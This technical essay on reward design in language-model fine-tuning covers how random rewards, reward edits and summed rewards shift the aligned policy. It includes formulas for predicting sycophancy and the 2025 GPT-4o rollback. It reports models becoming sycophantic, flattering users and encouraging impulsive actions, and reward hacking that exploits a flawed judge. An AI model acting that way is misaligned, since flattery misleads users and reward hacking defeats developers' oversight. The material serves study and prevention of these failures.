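If a coin toss decides every reward, all responses have the same expected reward. All policies are then equally good if there is no KL penalty, and if there is one, the aligned policy is the reference policy. Yet in 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

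Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping favours behaviour the model already produces often, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the responses are. Random rewards also harm more accurate models less, because fewer of their rewarded answers are wrong.

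The test may also be flawed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems. When the researchers trained it on newly generated calculations, only correct rewards improved it steadily. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on synthetic problems. The study used two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after it had started on a more specialised mix of data. Both versions trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, so any difference in their gains must come from the version being trained. With responses from the earlier version, average accuracy rose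 by 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. With responses from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points.

The prompt also affects the result. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

The best runs exaggerate the effect, since random updates will improve some runs and worsen others. The averages are better evidence, but they may also be biased upwards, because a model that starts at 13.5% has much more room to improve than to get worse.

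## Checking a change to a reward before training on it

A developer who edits a reward function can often predict the effect before paying for a training run. Let δ(x, y) be the new reward minus the old one. If β and the reference policy stay the same, the edit multiplies each term in the formula for the aligned policy by another factor of exp(δ/β), so

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) exp(δ(x, y)/β), renormalised.

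In the formula for the new aligned policy, the old aligned policy replaces the reference policy, and the change in reward, δ, replaces the reward. Raising one response's reward by about 0.7β relative to another's doubles the odds that the policy produces the first rather than the second, and raising it by about 2.3β multiplies those odds by ten.

### Computing the difference and reading it

The developer first has to hold everything except the reward constant. δ should be computed from the scores that enter the objective, after any capping or normalising, because this processing can remove a difference between two reward models' raw scores or create one. If β or the reference policy also changes, the factor exp(δ/β) becomes exp(r_new/β_new − r_old/β_old), multiplied by the ratio of the new reference probability to the old one.

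The next step is to sample several responses per prompt from the old model, score them under both rewards, and subtract each prompt's average δ from the δ of each response. This removes shifts that depend only on the prompt. The remainder falls into one of four cases.

| What remains of δ | Effect on the aligned policy |
|---|---|
| Zero | None |
| The same multiple of the old reward's deviations from its average, on every prompt | Same as changing β, so the developer can undo it |
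| A multiple that varies between prompts | Each prompt gets its own β, and no single β undoes it |
| Anything else | The trade-offs between responses change |

Whether a leftover difference counts as zero depends on β. A difference of 0.01 is negligible at β = 1, but at β = 0.004 it changes the odds by a factor of 12. For small edits, the variance of the leftover difference, divided by 2β, approximates the loss from training on the new reward if the old one was right.

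It can also help to simplify the reward before reading it. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) proposed replacing a learned reward function with a simpler equivalent one and visualising the result. For the robot at the junction, the shaped rewards were −3 for turning left, 5 for turning right and −7 for finishing. Removing the shaping gives 1, 0 and 3, which a person can check at a glance. With a KL penalty, the simplified version must keep the original scale. Dividing the rewards by β makes them easier to read without losing information, because differences between them then give the changes in log-odds directly.

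### Predicting a named behaviour

Suppose that in the running example, response B agrees with a mistake in the prompt, while A and C correct it. The old rewards are (0, 1, 2), β = 1, and the aligned policy is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The developer switches to rewards of (1, 2.5, 3), so δ is (1, 1.5, 1). Subtracting the average of δ under the old policy leaves (−0.146, 0.354, −0.146), which isn't a multiple of the old reward's deviations. Adding 1 to every reward has no effect, but the extra 0.5 for B multiplies its odds by exp(0.5), or 1.65. The new policy is (0.150, 0.405, 0.445), so the model agrees with the mistake 40.5% of the time instead of 29.2%.

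For any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a mistake, the predicted change in its average is

Cov(g, exp(δ/β)) / E[exp(δ/β)],

with both terms taken under the old policy, separately for each prompt. This follows because the new average of g is E[g exp(δ/β)] / E[exp(δ/β)], and subtracting the old average leaves the covariance on top. In the example, it gives 0.134/1.189, or 11.3 percentage points.

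Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this formula for the step from a base model to its aligned policy, where the whole reward plays the part of δ. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so in their notation a larger β permits more drift. For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, they rewrite the change as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[exp(δ/β)],

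where p is the old frequency of the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights exp(δ/β) of responses with and without it. They add that the effect nearly disappears when the model almost never shows the behaviour. That is true only if m₁ is moderate. In an earlier example, a reward error at β = 0.05 took a response from a probability of 0.01% to 69%.

When δ is small compared with β, the change is approximately Cov(g, δ)/β, and its direction depends only on which group has the higher average δ. Larger edits can reverse that direction. Suppose half of all responses agree with the user and the other half correct the user. The edit subtracts 0.1 from the reward of 99% of the agreeing responses, adds 5 to the other 1%, and leaves the correcting responses unchanged. Agreeing responses lose reward on average, so the approximation predicts that their share will drop by about one percentage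 point. At β = 1, the exact formula predicts a rise from 50% to 70%, almost entirely because of the rare responses that gained 5.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This figure doesn't reflect how often a model would agree or correct the user without being told to. When they selected the best of N responses from a separate model, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

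They also derive the smallest correction, which is to subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response that shows the behaviour. This returns the behaviour to its old frequency, and the resulting policy is the closest one to π_new, in KL divergence, that doesn't increase the behaviour. They haven't tested this penalty in training, and it needs a reliable detector. It also controls only the behaviour's total frequency, not which responses show it. In the example with rare responses, the penalty would bring agreement back to 50%, but the 1% whose reward rose by 5 would make up 62% of the agreeing responses. A developer should therefore also read the responses with the largest weights, which may reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to name.

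### Why adding rewards undoes harmlessness

Most edits involve a sum of several rewards, and a change that is harmless to one reward alone may not be when that reward is part of a sum. Suppose a correct but curt answer earns 1 for correctness and 0 for friendliness, while a wrong but friendly one earns 0 and 0.8. The correct answer has the higher total, 1 to 0.8. Doubling the friendliness scores gives the wrong answer the higher total, 1.6 to 1, even without a KL penalty. Rescaling a single reward under a KL penalty can change the aligned policy for the same reason, since the penalty is a second term in the sum.

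Prompt-only shifts, correct shaping, and noise that averages to zero for each response remain harmless when the reward is a sum of several terms. Rescaling is harmless only if it applies to every term, including the penalty.

A developer's weights are therefore a poor guide to the real trade-off unless the rewards have similar spreads. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that a reward with a large variance can dominate a sum even at a small weight, and recommends logging each reward's actual contribution. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it rescales the whole sum. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which trained an image generator on a preference score and a 0/1 checklist, points out that the reward with the highest variance also dominates that standard deviation.

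One remedy is to normalise each reward separately within the group of responses and then add the results. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed this for language models. In a group of two, GRPO's advantages depend only on which response is better, while GDPO's are twice as large when the better response passes two more pass/fail tests than the other as when it passes one more. On a tool-use benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. With a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it reached 29.3% and never learned the required output format. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) found that separate normalisation in a speech model prevented the reward with the larger spread from having more influence.

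Normalising each reward separately can still change the trade-off between them. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and only one, a correct one, is too long. That response gets a normalised length reward of −3.87, because no other response is too long, and a normalised correctness reward of only 1. Its total of −2.87 is below the −0.74 of a wrong answer of acceptable length, although both have a raw total of 1. A rare failure is penalised more than a common one, regardless of its importance. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO as still weighting the rewards implicitly. *What Broke & Why* reports that normalising each reward separately diluted the correctness reward and gave worse results.

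That advice and the GDPO experiments both support another remedy, which is to give the secondary reward only for correct answers. Liu and colleagues first cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, but this barely changed how many of its answers to AIME mathematics problems were too long. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, the GDPO-trained model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

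The centred log-sigmoid transformation of Wang and colleagues, log σ(r − r_ref), has a similar effect without a hard threshold. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is the log-probability that a response beats its reference. The sum of two such terms is the log-probability that the response beats both references, provided the two judgements are independent once the response is fixed. At β = 1, the aligned policy is then the starting model's distribution conditioned on the response beating both references.

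The reference rewards now act as weights. Lowering one makes that test easier to pass, so training concentrates on the other. When combining helpfulness with harmlessness, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores. They also found that subtracting the reference alone didn't change the results, as expected for a prompt-only shift, and that applying log σ without subtracting it made them worse. A later variant, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), trains on the probability itself instead of its logarithm. This limits how much a response can lose as well as how much it can gain, so a terrible response is penalized little more than a bad one.

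Other methods from 2026 adjust the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) does this because rewards improve at different stages. In its experiments, correctness levelled off early while format was still changing. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use fixed statistics to put rule-based and reward-model scores on a common scale, then change the weights according to difficulty, risk and overlap. The fixed scaling is easy to check in advance because it defines one δ for the whole run. But δ changes when the weights do, so a developer would have to repeat the check during training.

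### Two edits at OpenAI

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

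This fits the account of sums above, but it doesn't establish how much the new reward mattered. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI didn't report any weights or scales, or results from a model trained without the ratings. "Weakened" could mean that the main reward received a smaller share of a fixed total, or that its gaps stayed the same and the new reward outweighed them. Comparing the old and new totals would capture both cases.

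The account is better evidence about testing. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Offline evaluations and a small user trial also looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, and a covariance test could have flagged the problem only if someone had thought to include sycophancy in it.

Some second-hand evidence suggests that user ratings can cause such shifts. Xu and colleagues describe experiments at Meta in which training a model to earn "Like" reactions made its tone friendlier but reduced its helpfulness. The model also said "Bye!" up to four times as often.

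A year later, OpenAI traced its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a specific reward. Once GPT-5.1 was out, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, in 76.2% of the datasets audited, a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs with these words than to other outputs for the same task. This comparison is essentially the small-δ covariance test, but OpenAI ran it only after the habit had spread. Because OpenAI identified both the reward and the behaviour and compared outputs within tasks, the evidence that the reward caused the habit is much stronger than for GPT-4o.

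The goblin case also shows that the formula doesn't account for effects on other prompts. Developers applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, so δ was zero everywhere else and the aligned policy should have stayed the same there. Yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training with one can affect its responses to others. OpenAI adds that later training on the model's own outputs may have reinforced the habit. Tests of a reward edit should therefore include prompts to which the edit doesn't apply.

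### When samples from the old policy aren't enough

Reweighting fails when a few responses carry nearly all the weight. If δ is normally distributed within a prompt, with standard deviation s, then n weighted samples are about as informative as n exp(−s²/β²) unweighted ones. A hundred weighted samples are equivalent to about 37 unweighted ones when s = β, but to fewer than 2 when s = 2β. The earlier study that forecast the effect of switching reward models used β = 0.005, so a standard deviation of only 0.01 would leave the equivalent of fewer than 2 samples out of a hundred. That study used the covariance with δ itself, which needs far fewer samples.

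More samples don't help much if the bad outputs are rare. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that occasionally produces bad outputs, which an automated judge wrongly prefers. Experts label a sample of outputs, and each label corrects the judge on that output only. If there are 1,000 bad outputs with a total probability of 0.1%, their theorem implies that even 1.8 million labels on ordinary samples would, with 95% probability, leave some bad outputs uncorrected for training to exploit. About 20,000 labels would be enough, with the same probability, if the samples came from a distribution they call the envelope. It starts from the policy trained on the current judge and gives extra weight to that policy's less likely outputs, to cover the policies that a somewhat different reward could produce.

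In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with base model samples did not. Someone editing a reward can run a similar check by inspecting responses from a short trial run on the new reward as well as from the old model.

Extreme rewards can make the KL penalty ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a very high reward falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference policy exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t², so it exceeds a million with probability one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to 0.001% increases the average reward by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015. If those high rewards are errors, the new policy is no better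 than the reference policy, because 99.999% of its responses are unchanged. With such rewards, the sum Z(x) is infinite at every β, so no aligned policy exists and the formula for δ does not apply.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises the true quality of the aligned policy without limit. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, and found that using the best one 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward at a KL divergence of about 13. They doubt, though, that real errors are independent of quality. Rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed when response length is limited, but a few enormous scores would have much the same effect, and capping the reward removes those scores.

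Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. For the policy in the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6, roughly 30,000 times the KL divergence. They prove that limiting this kind of divergence also limits the reward a policy can gain from a broad class of heavy tails. With this penalty, the aligned policy no longer has the exponential form, so the rule for δ doesn't apply.

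The rule assumes that the model alone determines the text, which isn't true when the model uses tools. If a search engine returns a good result half the time, weighting whole transcripts by exp(δ/β) also favours the lucky searches, which training can't make more common. The developer needs the expected effect of each action instead, as in the token-level formula with Q-values. A prompt-only shift can also stop being harmless. Adding 1 to every score that follows a search result rewards searching, because the model chose to search, even though the bonus looks like a shift that depends only on the text so far. If the tools later behave differently, a redistribution that was harmless before may not be, as the transfer theorem showed for robots.
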